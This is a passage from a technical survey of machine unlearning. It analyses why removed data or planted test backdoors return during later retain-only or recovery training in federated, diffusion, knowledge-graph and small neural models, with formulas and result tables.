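Both edits start from the same model and use the same data, so the inputs overlap equally in both cases. Overlap alone therefore does not move a model back toward its earlier state. Later training does this only if there is also a gradient on the retain loss, which here comes from the damage to the retain prediction.

A partial return also doesn't prove that the model kept information about the forget set. Training from zero on the retain example alone gives the weights $(1,0)$, which predict 0.6 for the forget example. The unlearned model's prediction recovered only to 0.36, so the model would pass Siddiqui and colleagues' relearning test even though its weights had moved back towards the original.

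### Backdoors that return in federated learning

In federated learning, several parties called clients train a common model without pooling their data. Each client computes an update on its own data, and a server averages the updates. When a client leaves and asks for its data to be removed, unlearning usually lowers the model's accuracy somewhat, and the remaining clients train it further to recover that accuracy. This recovery training is retain-only fine-tuning, and it is a normal part of federated unlearning.

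Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation*, reported that recovery training often restored what unlearning had removed, which they called model reverting. To test for it, they planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to the departing client's training images and changing the labels, so that the shared model learned to give a false label to images containing the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the false label.

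A backdoor avoids the problem with typical examples because the remaining clients have no triggered images, so the network cannot learn the backdoor from their data. In networks retrained without the departing client, the attack succeeded at most 6.9% of the time.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with ten clients, each holding images from half the classes. Before unlearning, the attack success rate was 75.4% and accuracy for the remaining clients was 65.8%.

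| Method | Attack success after unlearning | Attack success after recovery | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRecovery | 10.2% | 59.8% | 47.6% | 64.3% |
| EWCSGA | 0.0% | 59.2% | 38.1% | 65.2% |
| FUPGA | 0.0% | 60.2% | 38.8% | 65.8% |
| MoDe | 6.6% | 3.5% | 19.9% | 58.2% |
| FedOSD without projection | 0.0% | 34.0% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| FedOSD | 0.0% | 1.6–2.4% | 60.2% | 65.9% |

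EWCSGA and FUPGA are restrained forms of gradient ascent, FedRecovery uses gradients stored during the original training, and FedOSD is Pan and colleagues' own method. The largest reversal occurred on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, when each client held only two classes. EWCSGA cut attack success from 99.1% to zero, and recovery training brought it back to 93.5%.

Pan and colleagues also tracked the distance between the unlearned model and the original during recovery training. For FedRecovery, EWCSGA and FUPGA, this distance shrank while attack success rose. The image-classifier experiments lacked this measurement, and the result agrees with the two-weight model. Unlearning had raised the loss for the remaining clients without moving the model far from the original, so the gradients that reduced this loss also moved the model back toward it.

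FedOSD blocks that movement. Write $u=\theta-\theta_o$ for the current model's displacement from the original. Since training steps go against the gradient, a client's gradient $g$ leads back towards the original when $g\cdot u>0$. In that case FedOSD removes the offending part,

$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u,$$

and rescales the result to the length of $g$. Each remaining client makes this correction itself, with a fresh $u$ every round, and sends the server only the projected gradient. Each projected step is at right angles to the line back to the original, so the distance cannot shrink.

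The two FedOSD rows in the table differ only in this projection. Attack success rose to 34.0% without it but stayed near 2% with it, and the model recovered just as much accuracy. The projection also reduced attack success from 24.4% to 2.1% on Fashion-MNIST and from 13.8% to 5.6% on CIFAR-100. Movement towards the original model therefore caused most of the backdoor's return, and the model could regain its accuracy without that movement.

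More damage did not lead to more return in MoDe, which lost the most accuracy and had the most to repair, yet its backdoor did not return. MoDe retrains a second network and uses it to update the unlearned model, so the repair may move the model towards that network instead of back to the original. If so, the direction of the repair affects whether the backdoor returns more than the size of the repair does.

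FedOSD's unlearning step resembles the right-angle edit in the two-weight model because it is orthogonal to the gradients of all the remaining clients. But accuracy still fell by more than five percentage points, and without the projection the backdoor partly returned. Nine remaining clients supply only nine average gradients, which leaves most directions in parameter space unprotected. A step orthogonal to a client's average gradient also protects that client's average loss only if the step is small, and it does not protect the loss on each example.

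### Rollback as a positive inner product

The definition of rollback used in later work comes from Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *FedCARE*, which describes another federated method. They compare the change made by recovery training with the return direction $v=\theta_o-\theta_u$. If $\theta_{\text{rec}}$ is the model after recovery, rollback occurs when

$$\langle \theta_{\text{rec}}-\theta_u,\; v\rangle>0.$$

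In the two-weight model the inner product is $(0.6,0)\cdot(0.6,0.8)=0.36$, so its partial return counts as rollback.

This is a weaker condition than getting closer to the original. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert\theta_{\text{rec}}-\theta_o\rVert^2=\lVert v\rVert^2-2\langle\theta_{\text{rec}}-\theta_u,v\rangle+\lVert\theta_{\text{rec}}-\theta_u\rVert^2.$$

A model that moves slightly back toward the original and a long way sideways has a positive inner product with $v$ but ends further from the original than it began. A random movement also has a positive inner product with $v$ half the time. The cosine between the movement and $v$ is more informative than the sign of the inner product, because in a space of millions of dimensions it would be very close to zero for a random movement.

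FedCARE restrains recovery in two ways. The remaining clients freeze the backbone, meaning every layer except the last, and train only the last layer, the classifier head. The server then filters the combined update $\Delta w$ to the head. With $\hat v$ the unit vector from the unlearned head to the original head, it applies

$$\Delta w_{\text{safe}}=\Delta w-\max\big(0,\langle\Delta w,\hat v\rangle\big)\,\hat v.$$

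An update that leads away from the original head passes through unchanged, and an update that leads towards it loses that component.

In the two-weight model, this filter removes all movement along $(0.6,0.8)$, so retain training can only move the weights along $(0.8,-0.6)$ and ends at $(1,-0.75)$. The edit at right angles reached this same point directly. The retain prediction there is 1 and the forget prediction is 0.

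Li and colleagues tested FedCARE on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and ten clients whose data differed strongly. Attack success after recovery was 0% for FedCARE, FedOSD and retraining. It was 25.9% for MoDe, far above MoDe's results in Pan and colleagues' experiments, so its resistance seems to depend on the setting. FedCARE took 125 seconds to unlearn a client, while retraining took 7,892. Its accuracy on classes outside the unlearning target was 81.3%, against 81.6% for the retrained model.

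Removing the safeguards brought the backdoor back:

| Recovery training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of all layers | 45.8% |
| Filter on the head, backbone free | 29.6% or 36.6% |
| Backbone frozen, no filter | 20.7% |
| Backbone frozen and filter on the head | 0.0% |

The second row has two values because the paper's table and text give different ones. Either way, a filter on the head cannot stop a backdoor from returning through the rest of the network. Freezing the backbone prevents this, so the remaining 20.7% must have come through the head.

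Li and colleagues define rollback by an inner product but judge it by accuracy and attack success, which measure the model's behavior. Their results therefore don't show how much of the update from ordinary recovery training was along $v$.

The filter's guarantee is also limited because it blocks only one direction in the space of the head's weights. A ten-class ResNet-18 has 5,120 of these, excluding biases. Blocking one direction was enough in the two-weight model because the return direction was parallel to the forget input. With many forget examples, the return direction combines their effects, and an update orthogonal to it can raise one forget prediction while lowering another. A zero inner product therefore controls only the forget set's total response, and only to first order, so individual examples can still recover. The filter worked for a backdoor, where every forget example carries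 the same trigger, but a varied forget set would be a harder test.

### Networks trained on logical formulas

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied two-layer networks small enough that one can read the weights directly. Each network learns a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each bracket is a clause, and the network should answer yes when every variable in at least one clause is true. After training, some hidden units have large weights on the variables of particular clauses, and others suppress false alarms. Unlearning removes one or two target clauses and keeps the rest as controls.

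Kodama and colleagues compared gradient ascent with two other methods. The task-vector method trains the network further on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network, from random weights, to copy the original network's answers on data without the target clause. They chose settings that reduced detection of the target clause to zero while preserving detection of the other clauses as well as possible.

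They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 steps and recorded when it again detected the target clause 80% of the time. The medians below cover only the runs that reached this level.

| Unlearning method | Fine-tuning data | Separate variables: median steps | Separate variables: runs that failed | Common variables: median steps | Common variables: runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Target clause | 7 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
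| Gradient ascent | Other clauses | 37 | 54% | 25 | 17% |
| Gradient ascent | All clauses | 9 | 0% | 8 | 0% |
| Task vector | Target clause | 10 | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| Task vector | Other clauses | 14 | 17% | 6 | 0% |
| Task vector | All clauses | 10 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| Distillation | Target clause | 17 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Distillation | Other clauses | none | 100% | 59 | 94% |
| Distillation | All clauses | none | 100% | none | 100% |

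Fine-tuning on other clauses restored the target in 46% of runs after gradient ascent and in 83% after the task-vector method, even when the clauses shared no variables. When some clauses shared variables, the rates rose to 83% and 100%. More overlap between retain and forget data made recovery more frequent and faster, as the two-weight model predicts.

Two facts help explain why training on clauses that share no variables with the target clause can still restore it. Every input contains more true variables than a clause needs, so an example of another clause can include true variables from the target clause. One hidden unit can also serve several clauses, so training on one of them changes a unit that the target clause depends on.

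The distilled network, the closest here to a retrained model, almost never recovered the target when trained on other clauses. This suggests that the edited networks had kept something about the target. But the control is imperfect, because the distilled network also failed to relearn the target when trained on all the clauses, including the target itself. It may have been slow to learn anything new at the low learning rate used for recovery.

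### What the cosine distances measure

Kodama and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the original and unlearned weights for the clauses, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. With separate variables, the distance was between 0.000 and 0.002 after gradient ascent and between 0.004 and 0.017 after the task-vector method. The largest of these distances is an angle of about 11 degrees, so both methods removed a clause from the output while barely changing the direction of the weights that encoded it.

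The distance for distillation was about 1.0, but this is weak evidence of what the new network encodes, because its hidden units start from different random weights and may be in a different order from the original's.

### Whether the parallel fraction shows a return

Kodama and colleagues wanted to know whether fine-tuning reversed the unlearning step or revived the clause through something like random drift. For each hidden unit and clause, let $d_0$ be the difference between the original and unlearned weights on that clause's variables, and $d_f$ the change made by fine-tuning. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and reported the parallel fraction

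$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}=\frac{|d_f\cdot d_0|}{\lVert d_f\rVert\,\lVert d_0\rVert}.$$

For the task-vector method, the average fraction ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across all types of data, unit and clause. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a directed reversal.

However, the fraction is a ratio of lengths, so it has no sign. It equals 1 whether fine-tuning takes the weights straight back to the original or pushes them further along the unlearning step. Dropping the absolute value would give the cosine with the return direction, which would distinguish the two cases using the same weights. For the target clause, fine-tuning probably moved the weights back, since the network began to detect the clause again. There is no such evidence for the control clauses, which the network could detect all along.

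After fine-tuning on unrelated clauses, the control clauses also scored about as high as the targets, with averages of 0.96 to 0.99 for controls and 0.99 to 1.00 for targets. The change was therefore not specific to the clause that unlearning had removed. Fine-tuning may have undone the whole edit, including its side effects on the controls, but the symmetry of the task suggests a more ordinary explanation.

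All the variables in a clause play the same role in the formula. If a hidden unit gives them similar weights, almost any training on these data will raise or lower those weights together. Both $d_0$ and $d_f$ then lie close to the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$, and the parallel fraction is close to 1 whatever caused the change. Two random directions in four dimensions would give a parallel fraction of about 0.42 on average, so a value near 1 rules out drift that treats every direction alike, but not drift that follows the symmetry of the clause.

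Results for gradient ascent varied more and fit this explanation only partly. Target clauses scored 0.85 to 1.00 and control clauses 0.71 to 0.99. Most of the low control scores occurred where clauses shared variables or fine-tuning used the original data. Shared variables break the symmetry, which could lower the score. The gap between targets and controls could also mean that some of the movement was specific to the target.

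Recovery in these networks is well established, and so is the small size of the edits that preceded it. The weights probably returned along the same line for the target clauses, but confirming this still requires a signed measurement.

### A bound for linear diffusion models

Image generators show a similar recovery on a much larger scale. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) removed concepts from Stable Diffusion, which turns a text prompt into a picture, and then fine-tuned it on other images. In one task they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on 250 pictures of ten others. With an erasure method called ESD, a face classifier recognized the erased celebrities in 14.4% of the generated portraits before fine-tuning and 95.0% after. The rate rose from 0.0% to 69.3% for EraseDiff, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% for UCE, which edits certain attention weights by a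 direct formula. Ten other faces could hardly have taught the model what the 100 looked like, so most of the methods must have left that information in the weights.

To explain the recovery they analyzed a linear version of a diffusion model. Such a model learns to predict the random noise $\epsilon$ that has been mixed into a clean image $x_0$. With $\alpha_t$ setting the proportions, the corrupted image is

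$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon+\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0.$$ The linear model's prediction is $Wx_t$ and its loss is the average of $\lVert Wx_t-\epsilon\rVert^2$. Let $\mathcal C$ be the set of directions that represent the erased concept and $P_{\mathcal C}$ the projection onto it. Unlearning has succeeded when $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$, so that the model predicts nothing along those directions.

Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that the gradient from fine-tuning then has a component in $\mathcal C$ of at least

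$$\lVert P_{\mathcal C}\nabla L_t\rVert\ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $\mathcal C$ and the directions spanned by the fine-tuning gradients. A companion bound divides this quantity by the curvature of the loss. Where the loss is flat, even a small gradient produces a large change in the weights. They conclude that any overlap is enough to bring a concept back.

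Working out the gradient exactly leads to a different reading. Averaging over the noise gives $\nabla L_t=2(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I)$, where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the corrupted images. Once $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$, the first term vanishes in $\mathcal C$ and leaves

$$P_{\mathcal C}\nabla L_t=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal C}.$$

This expression does not depend on the fine-tuning images, so the gradient into the erased directions is the same whether they show celebrities, cars or nothing. Overlap therefore does not drive this gradient. It arises because the noise covers every direction, including the erased ones, and a model that predicts no noise there makes an error that any data can correct. The bound is true but is of little use for identifying which data are dangerous.

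A single erased direction also shows why movement into $\mathcal C$ need not restore the concept. If the training images have variance $\sigma^2$ along that direction, the best weight is

$$w^*=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t\sigma^2+1-\alpha_t}.$$

When $\alpha_t=0.5$, an original model trained on images with variance 1 along this direction has a weight of 0.71, and unlearning sets it to 0. Fine-tuning on images that don't vary along this direction then pulls the weight towards 1.41, where the model treats anything along it as noise. The weight passes its original value on the way and ends as far above it as it started below. The change in the weight has a positive inner product with the return direction throughout, so FedCARE's definition counts it as rollback, although the final model has not relearned the concept.

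Both the linear analysis and the two-weight model require a remaining gradient. In the linear analysis, the unlearning step itself leaves one, because it moves the weights to a point that would not minimize the loss on any training data. The analysis does not explain why the faces returned in Stable Diffusion.

### Which part of an edit survives

The most complete account of the mechanism concerns knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). An embedding model represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers and scores a triple by combining its three lists. These models keep training as new facts arrive. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) asked whether facts removed from a model return during this ordinary training, which includes none of the forgotten facts.

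The analysis uses the gradient of each fact's score with respect to the weights. A training step on one fact changes another fact's score according to the inner product of their gradients. The table of these inner products is called the tangent kernel. If the gradients stay fixed, the scores are linear in the weights, and the two-weight calculation extends to any number of weights.

Let $\delta=\theta_u-\theta_o$ be the edit made by unlearning, and let $\Phi$ contain the gradients of the facts used in later training, one per row. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has eigenvectors, which are independent directions in parameter space, with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ that say how strongly each direction affects those facts. If later training restores the facts' original scores by $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$, the share of the edit that survives along direction $k$ is

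$$(1-\eta\lambda_k)^T.$$

Later training undoes the unlearning edit quickly in directions where the loss on its own data curves steeply, slowly where the loss curves gently, and not at all where it is flat. In the two-weight model, the Hessian eigenvalue, which measures this curvature, is 1 along the retain input and 0 along the second weight. Ten steps of size 0.1 leave $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the edit to the first weight and all of the edit to the second. By then the forget prediction has risen to 0.23, and it approaches 0.36 with further training.

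The formula also makes rollback the expected result. If $a_k$ is the size of the edit along direction $k$, the inner product between the later movement and the return direction is

$$\sum_k\big(1-(1-\eta\lambda_k)^T\big)\,a_k^2.$$

With small enough steps, no term in this sum can be negative, and the sum is zero only if the edit left every score on the later training data unchanged. In a linear model that starts from a good fit, resumed training will therefore cause some rollback of any unlearning step that changed the model's scores on the retained data. A positive sign alone is weak evidence of anything more specific. Methods differ in how much of the edit is reversed and in whether the model also recovers the forget set.

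### Testing the account on knowledge graphs

Fazel and colleagues removed 10% of the training facts from FB15k-237, a graph of 14,541 entities. They measured knowledge of the forgotten facts by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking. Because facts in a graph help to predict one another, further training also improves a retrained model's predictions of the forgotten facts. They therefore gave a retrained model the same further training as the unlearned model and subtracted its gain from the unlearned model's gain, calling the difference leakage.

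In one run, the score on forgotten facts rose by 0.088 for a model unlearned with GraphDPO and by 0.038 for the retrained model, so more than two fifths of the apparent recovery was inference from facts that both models were allowed to keep. Across seven runs with the most damaging of 48 training schedules, leakage for GraphDPO averaged 0.044, about 76% of the knowledge that separated the original model from the retrained one.

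To locate the recovery, they also copied one group of weights at a time from the model after further training into the model before it. Copying only the embeddings of entities that appear in forgotten facts reproduced 95% to 105% of the recovery, while copying only the relation embeddings reproduced almost none. This supports the idea that the recovery occurs through weights that forgotten and retained facts share. The test is coarse, though, because those entities make up 11,412 of the 14,541 entities, and the retrained model, which had no edit to undo, gave the same result.

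A better test is to change the unlearning step, as Fazel and colleagues do with their method, KAU. It predicts how later training will move the weights and adjusts that step so that the targeted facts stay forgotten after the movement. It also keeps the scores of retained facts near their original values, so later training has less damage to repair. Removing this second part raised leakage by almost half. As in the two-weight model, damage to retained facts produces the gradient that brings forgotten ones back.

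With forgetting held equal across methods, leakage was 0.0250 for an ordinary unlearning loss. It fell to 0.0158 when the edit was restricted to directions orthogonal to the retained facts' gradients, and to 0.0111 with KAU. Later training never reversed the equivalent restricted edit in the two-weight model, but here the restriction left more than half of the leakage.

This is partly because later training also included new facts, whose gradients point in directions the retained facts do not cover. When Fazel and colleagues trained only on facts that no model had seen before, GraphDPO still showed 68% of its usual leakage. New data about the same entities can undo an edit that protects the old retain set, much as unseen test images revived forgotten photographs in the image classifiers. The gradients also change as the weights move, which the formula does not account for.

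A direct check of KAU's predictions shows the size of that error. For 1,000 forgotten facts, the correlation between the predicted and actual recovery of each fact's score was 0.53, and the rank correlation was only 0.21. The 20% of facts with the highest predicted recovery recovered most, by 0.459 on average, compared with 0.003 for the 20% with the lowest. But the average predicted change was −0.009, while the actual average was a recovery of 0.159. Even in a model where each score depends on just three lists of numbers, the linear account is better for identifying the facts most at risk of returning than for predicting how far they will return.

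## How related data make the two regions overlap

Later training restores a model's performance on removed data largely by repairing the damage that unlearning did to its performance on retained data. The amount of damage depends on how closely the removed and retained data are related, because related data make the forget and retain regions overlap substantially.

A linear model with two weights shows how. Suppose each set is a single input of length 1, and a model fits an input if its prediction error is at most $\delta$. The retain region is then a strip of width $2\delta$ in the plane of the weights, and the forget region is another strip of the same width. If $c$ is the cosine between the two inputs, the strips cross in a parallelogram of area

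$$\frac{4\delta^2}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

The forget and retain strips overlap even when their inputs are at right angles, so related data change only the size and shape of the overlap. At right angles, the overlap is a square and is at its smallest. At a cosine of 0.95, it is 3.2 times as large and stretches along both strips, so the weights must move further to leave the forget region while staying in the retain region. If the inputs and their targets are identical, the strips coincide, and the weights cannot leave one without leaving the other.

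### Ascent on a random forget set

Examples drawn at random for removal come from the same distribution as the examples that stay. *Ascent Fails to Forget* uses this fact to bound the gap between the retrained model's accuracy on the $n_f$ forget examples and its true test accuracy:

$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{forget}}|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n_f\epsilon^2}.$$

With 500 forget examples, the chance of a gap of ten percentage points or more is below 1 in 10,000. If retraining gives 90% test accuracy, an unlearned model that classifies only half of a random forget set correctly almost certainly differs from the retrained one.

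The paper also concludes that lowering performance on a random forget set inevitably harms test performance. The bound does not prove this, because it applies only to a model whose weights are independent of the forget set, and gradient ascent on that set makes them depend on it. A large network could in principle learn wrong answers for 500 photographs without changing its other answers, just as it can learn a mislabeled training image. Its errors would then reveal which examples it was made to forget.

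Whether gradient ascent damages real networks therefore has to be tested. On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared 100 unlearned copies of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, with 100 retrained ones. For each image, they measured how much the distribution of classification margins differed between the two groups. Most runs of gradient ascent, with or without descent on the retain set, either left the model close to the original or broke it.

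The choice of images to remove also affected the outcome. No run made progress on a set of especially influential images. On another set, chosen by a similar criterion, some runs of combined ascent and descent worked, but they used about a quarter as much compute as retraining to remove 0.2% of the data. With only ten random images, some runs of plain ascent seemed to succeed, but they needed the right learning rate and stopping time, which are hard to choose without a retrained model for comparison.

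### Ascent that moves away from the retrained model

*Ascent Fails to Forget* uses a version of logistic regression, a linear classifier simple enough to solve exactly. The loss is exponential, with a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the weights. The examples fall into groups, each with its own weight $w$, and every example in a group has the same loss, $e^{-w}$. Forget loss and retain loss are therefore the same function within a group, as with the coinciding strips.

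Let $a$ be the ratio of forget to retain examples in one group and $b$ the same ratio for the whole dataset. Let $z$ be the group's share of the retain set divided by $\lambda$. With $W$ the Lambert function, which solves $W(z)e^{W(z)}=z$, the group's weight is

$$w_{\text{original}}=W\!\left(\frac{1+a}{1+b}\,z\right),\quad w_{\text{retrained}}=W(z),\quad w_{\text{ascent}}=W\!\left(\Big(1-\frac{a}{b}\Big)z\right),$$

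where the last is the stationary point of combined descent and ascent.

Suppose there are 900 retained and 100 forget examples, one group contains 300 of the former and 15 of the latter, and $\lambda=0.01$. The original weight is 2.52. Retraining raises it slightly, to 2.56, because the group is now a larger share of the data. Descent-ascent lowers it to 2.15. Every step towards that solution moves away from the retrained model, so stopping early does not help, and leaving the original model unchanged would be better.

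Under these formulas, the two solutions lie on opposite sides of the original only if $b^2/(1+2b)<a<b$, which here means between 4 and 33 forget examples in the group. If all 100 forget examples were in the group, retraining would lower the weight too. Ascent would then pass through the retrained value, and stopping there would give the same weight as retraining.

The paper also considers forget and retain examples that overlap only partly, with inputs $(1,\epsilon)$ and $(\epsilon,1)$. This case has no exact solution, but numerical bounds give a range of group sizes for which ascent still moves in the wrong direction. That range widens as the forget set's share of the data grows.

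### Ascent that settles in another minimum

The toy problem in which ascent and retraining reach different minima depends on cancellation. Its model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and scores a number $x$ by $ax+bx^2$. The data are clusters of identical examples:

| Position $x$ | Label | Examples | Examples to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | positive | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | negative | 1 | 0 |
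| 4 | positive | 4 | 2 |

The best boundary for the full data misclassifies only the example at 3, so it gets 13 of 14 right. After retraining without the two forget examples, the same boundary gets 11 of 12 right and is still the best. Under descent-ascent, the two forget examples at 4 exactly cancel the two retained ones, so the whole cluster drops out of the objective. A different boundary now gets all 10 remaining examples right, but it misclassifies the two retained examples at 4, so it gets 10 of 12 right on the full retain set.

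A contour plot shows the loss over the two weights. In the main panel, for the original data, a cross marks the global minimum and a circle marks a shallower local minimum. Two smaller panels show the landscapes for retraining and descent-ascent. The retraining contours are nearly the same as the original ones, and the cross is still the lowest point, but in the descent-ascent panel the lowest point is at the circle. Small sketches beside the contours show the decision boundary for each case, with the forgotten points in gray.

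Fine-tuning on the retain set may not repair this error, because the retain loss also has a local minimum near the circle and small gradient steps will not move the model out of it. This unlearned model does not return to its earlier state, although in this case returning would improve it.

### Coherence and escape from the original minimum

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, asked when combined descent and ascent leaves the original minimum at all. Near a minimum that fits every example, the gradient for example $i$ is approximately $H_i(\theta-\theta_o)$, where the Hessian $H_i$ describes the curvature of that example's loss. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on ascent and $\eta$ the step size. Along a direction in which the average retain and forget losses have curvatures $h_r$ and $h_f$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by an average of

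$$1-\eta\big[(1-\alpha)h_r-\alpha h_f\big].$$

If only the forget loss curves in that direction, the distance grows. If both losses curve equally, small steps shrink the distance whenever $\alpha$ is below one half, because descent on the retain loss outweighs ascent on the forget loss.

Random batches add noise, which can also push the model out. Chang and Khanna's analysis concerns this noise, and its central quantity is coherence, the extent to which examples curve the loss in the same directions. They measure the alignment of two examples by $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(H_iH_j)}$, which for a linear model with squared loss is just $|x_i\cdot x_j|$. To handle two sets, they pair each retained example $r$ with each forget example $f$ and mix the Hessians, $M_{rf}=c_rH_r+c_fH_f$. The coefficients add up to 1 and depend on $\alpha$, the batch size and the sizes of the sets. The squared alignment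 of two such pairs is

$$c_r^2\operatorname{tr}(H_rH_{r'})+c_f^2\operatorname{tr}(H_fH_{f'})+c_rc_f\big[\operatorname{tr}(H_rH_{f'})+\operatorname{tr}(H_fH_{r'})\big].$$

These terms are the retain-retain, forget-forget and retain-forget parts of coherence. The overall coherence $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of pair alignments, divided by the largest curvature of any pair.

Write $\bar M$ for the average of the $M_{rf}$, $B$ for the batch size and $n_r$ for the number of retained examples. The model is certain to escape the minimum if

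$$\lambda_{\max}(\bar M)\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\eta\Big[(1-\alpha)\,n_f\sqrt{n_r/B-1}+\alpha\,n_r\sqrt{n_f/B-1}\Big]}.$$

Higher coherence raises this threshold, as do larger batches, because they are less noisy. With 50 examples in each set, a maximum curvature of 2 and a step size of 1, the condition holds for $\sigma$ up to about 212 with batches of 5, but only up to about 71 with batches of 25. A companion theorem gives a curvature below which a model can stay at the minimum. In simulations of 1,000 steps with artificial Hessians, both bounds closely followed the actual boundary between staying and escaping.

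When retain-forget coherence is high, ascent and descent should therefore mostly cancel, leaving the model near its original minimum. A stronger push can still drive the model out of the correlated region, but along directions that also raise the retain loss. Under the theory, success means only leaving that region, so a model that leaves by ruining its performance on everything also succeeds.

Chang and Khanna also argue that memorized data are easier to forget. In their theoretical setting, each input contains a signal common to its class and its own random noise. When a network relies on the noise, the curvature directions of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so coherence is low. Their theorem supports this only weakly, because it compares upper bounds on coherence, and these differ by at most a factor of two between very noisy and very clean data.

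The experiments support it better. Chang and Khanna trained a two-layer convolutional network on 50 such inputs and then made it unlearn 25 of them, repeating this over a grid of signal strengths and input sizes. Forget loss rose most at the settings where the network had fitted its training data but did badly on new data.

For a more realistic test, they added noise to CIFAR-10 images, trained ResNet-18 until it fitted them all, and unlearned 10% of them. After 250 steps, the forget loss was 0.18, 0.17 and 1.14 for noise variances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. After 450 steps it was 2.5, 2.9 and 5.6, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.3. Only the noisiest condition differs clearly from the others. Guessing evenly among ten classes would give a loss of 2.3, so a loss of 5.6 means the network was confidently wrong. The forget loss alone doesn't show whether the network also failed on the retain set.

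### Gradients before and after grokking

Grokking is a jump in generalization long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers first observed it in transformers learning modular arithmetic. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* compares networks from before and after this jump. For a ResNet, the cosine between the forget and retain gradients was 0.999 before the jump and 0.426 after it, so the angle between them grew from 2.57 to 64.78 degrees. For a smaller convolutional network, the cosine fell from 0.990 to 0.521. It is unclear which dataset the ResNet values describe, because the paper lists them under CIFAR-10 in one table and under SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, in another.

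To first order, the angle between the forget and retain gradients determines how much a model can forget without changing its retain loss. Removing the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient leaves 4.5% of its length at 2.57 degrees and 90% at 64.78 degrees. To raise the forget loss by the same amount, a step perpendicular to the retain gradient must therefore be 22 times as long as an unrestricted step before grokking, but only 1.1 times as long afterwards.

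Part of this change may come from finishing training. At a minimum of the total loss, the average forget and retain gradients, weighted by the size of each set, cancel except for the weight decay term, so without weight decay they would point in exactly opposite directions. A cosine near 1 is typical of a network that can still improve on both sets at once. The CIFAR-10 ResNet classified only 79% of its retain set correctly before grokking and all of it afterwards.

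The grokked network forgot more than the earlier one, but it also lost more retain accuracy. When the forget set was 15% of the images in two CIFAR-10 classes, SCRUB lowered forget accuracy from 86.3% to 85.4% when applied before grokking and from 100% to 79.5% when applied after it. Retain accuracy fell by less than one percentage point before grokking and by ten after. On SVHN, gradient ascent lowered the grokked network's forget accuracy to 6.4% and its retain accuracy to 48.5%. The retrained network scored 84.0% and 86.6%, so the greater forgetting moved the grokked network further from the original without bringing it closer to the retrained one.

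Flatness of the loss does not seem to explain the whole advantage of grokked networks. Spline-based networks had similar test accuracy and locally flat landscapes, but they had a gradient cosine of 0.815 and forgot less selectively.

These results and Chang and Khanna's both link easier forgetting to lower alignment between examples, but they differ on which kind of training lowers it. One paper finds that generalization makes forgetting easier, and the other finds that memorization does. The two findings may not conflict directly, because the ResNet had not memorized its training data before grokking. The comparison is therefore between a partly trained network and one that both fits its data and generalizes better.

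### Weights that serve both sets

Overlap also appears in individual weights. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, scored each weight of a network twice, by the average squared gradient of the loss on retained data and on forget data. This score estimates the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the weight affects the model's predictions on those data. They divided each score by a cutoff, set at a chosen quantile of that score across the network, and assigned roles as follows:

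- A weight serves the forget set alone if its forget score passes the cutoff and is more than $m$ times its retain score, for a chosen $m\ge1$.
- A weight serves the retain set alone under the reverse condition.
- A weight is shared if at least one score passes its cutoff but neither dominates.
- All other weights are free.

After a series of learning tasks, 89.97% of the weights were free and only 0.06% were used for the forget set alone. Of the roughly 10% in use, 59% to 95% were shared, depending on the dataset, which is about 6% to 9.5% of the whole network.

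The cutoffs partly determine these numbers. A quantile sets how many weights pass, and a larger $m$ moves weights from the one-sided roles into the shared one. The free and forget-only shares were the same on all three datasets, which suggests that they reflect the settings more than the data. A useful control would be to treat a random part of the retain set as the forget set and count again. If the shared fraction were the same, it would reflect how networks use their weights in general rather than a special relation between the original forget and retain sets.

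The method's results on whole classes and subclasses are better evidence that sharing weights matters. When Vahedifar and colleagues removed a whole class of CIFAR-100, forget accuracy fell to zero, the same as after retraining. When they tried to remove a subclass, ResNet-18 still classified 74.3% of the forget images correctly, compared with 24.0% after retraining. They explain that a subclass shares almost all of its important weights with its parent class, so the method has almost no weights to reset.

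### Which retained examples unlearning harms

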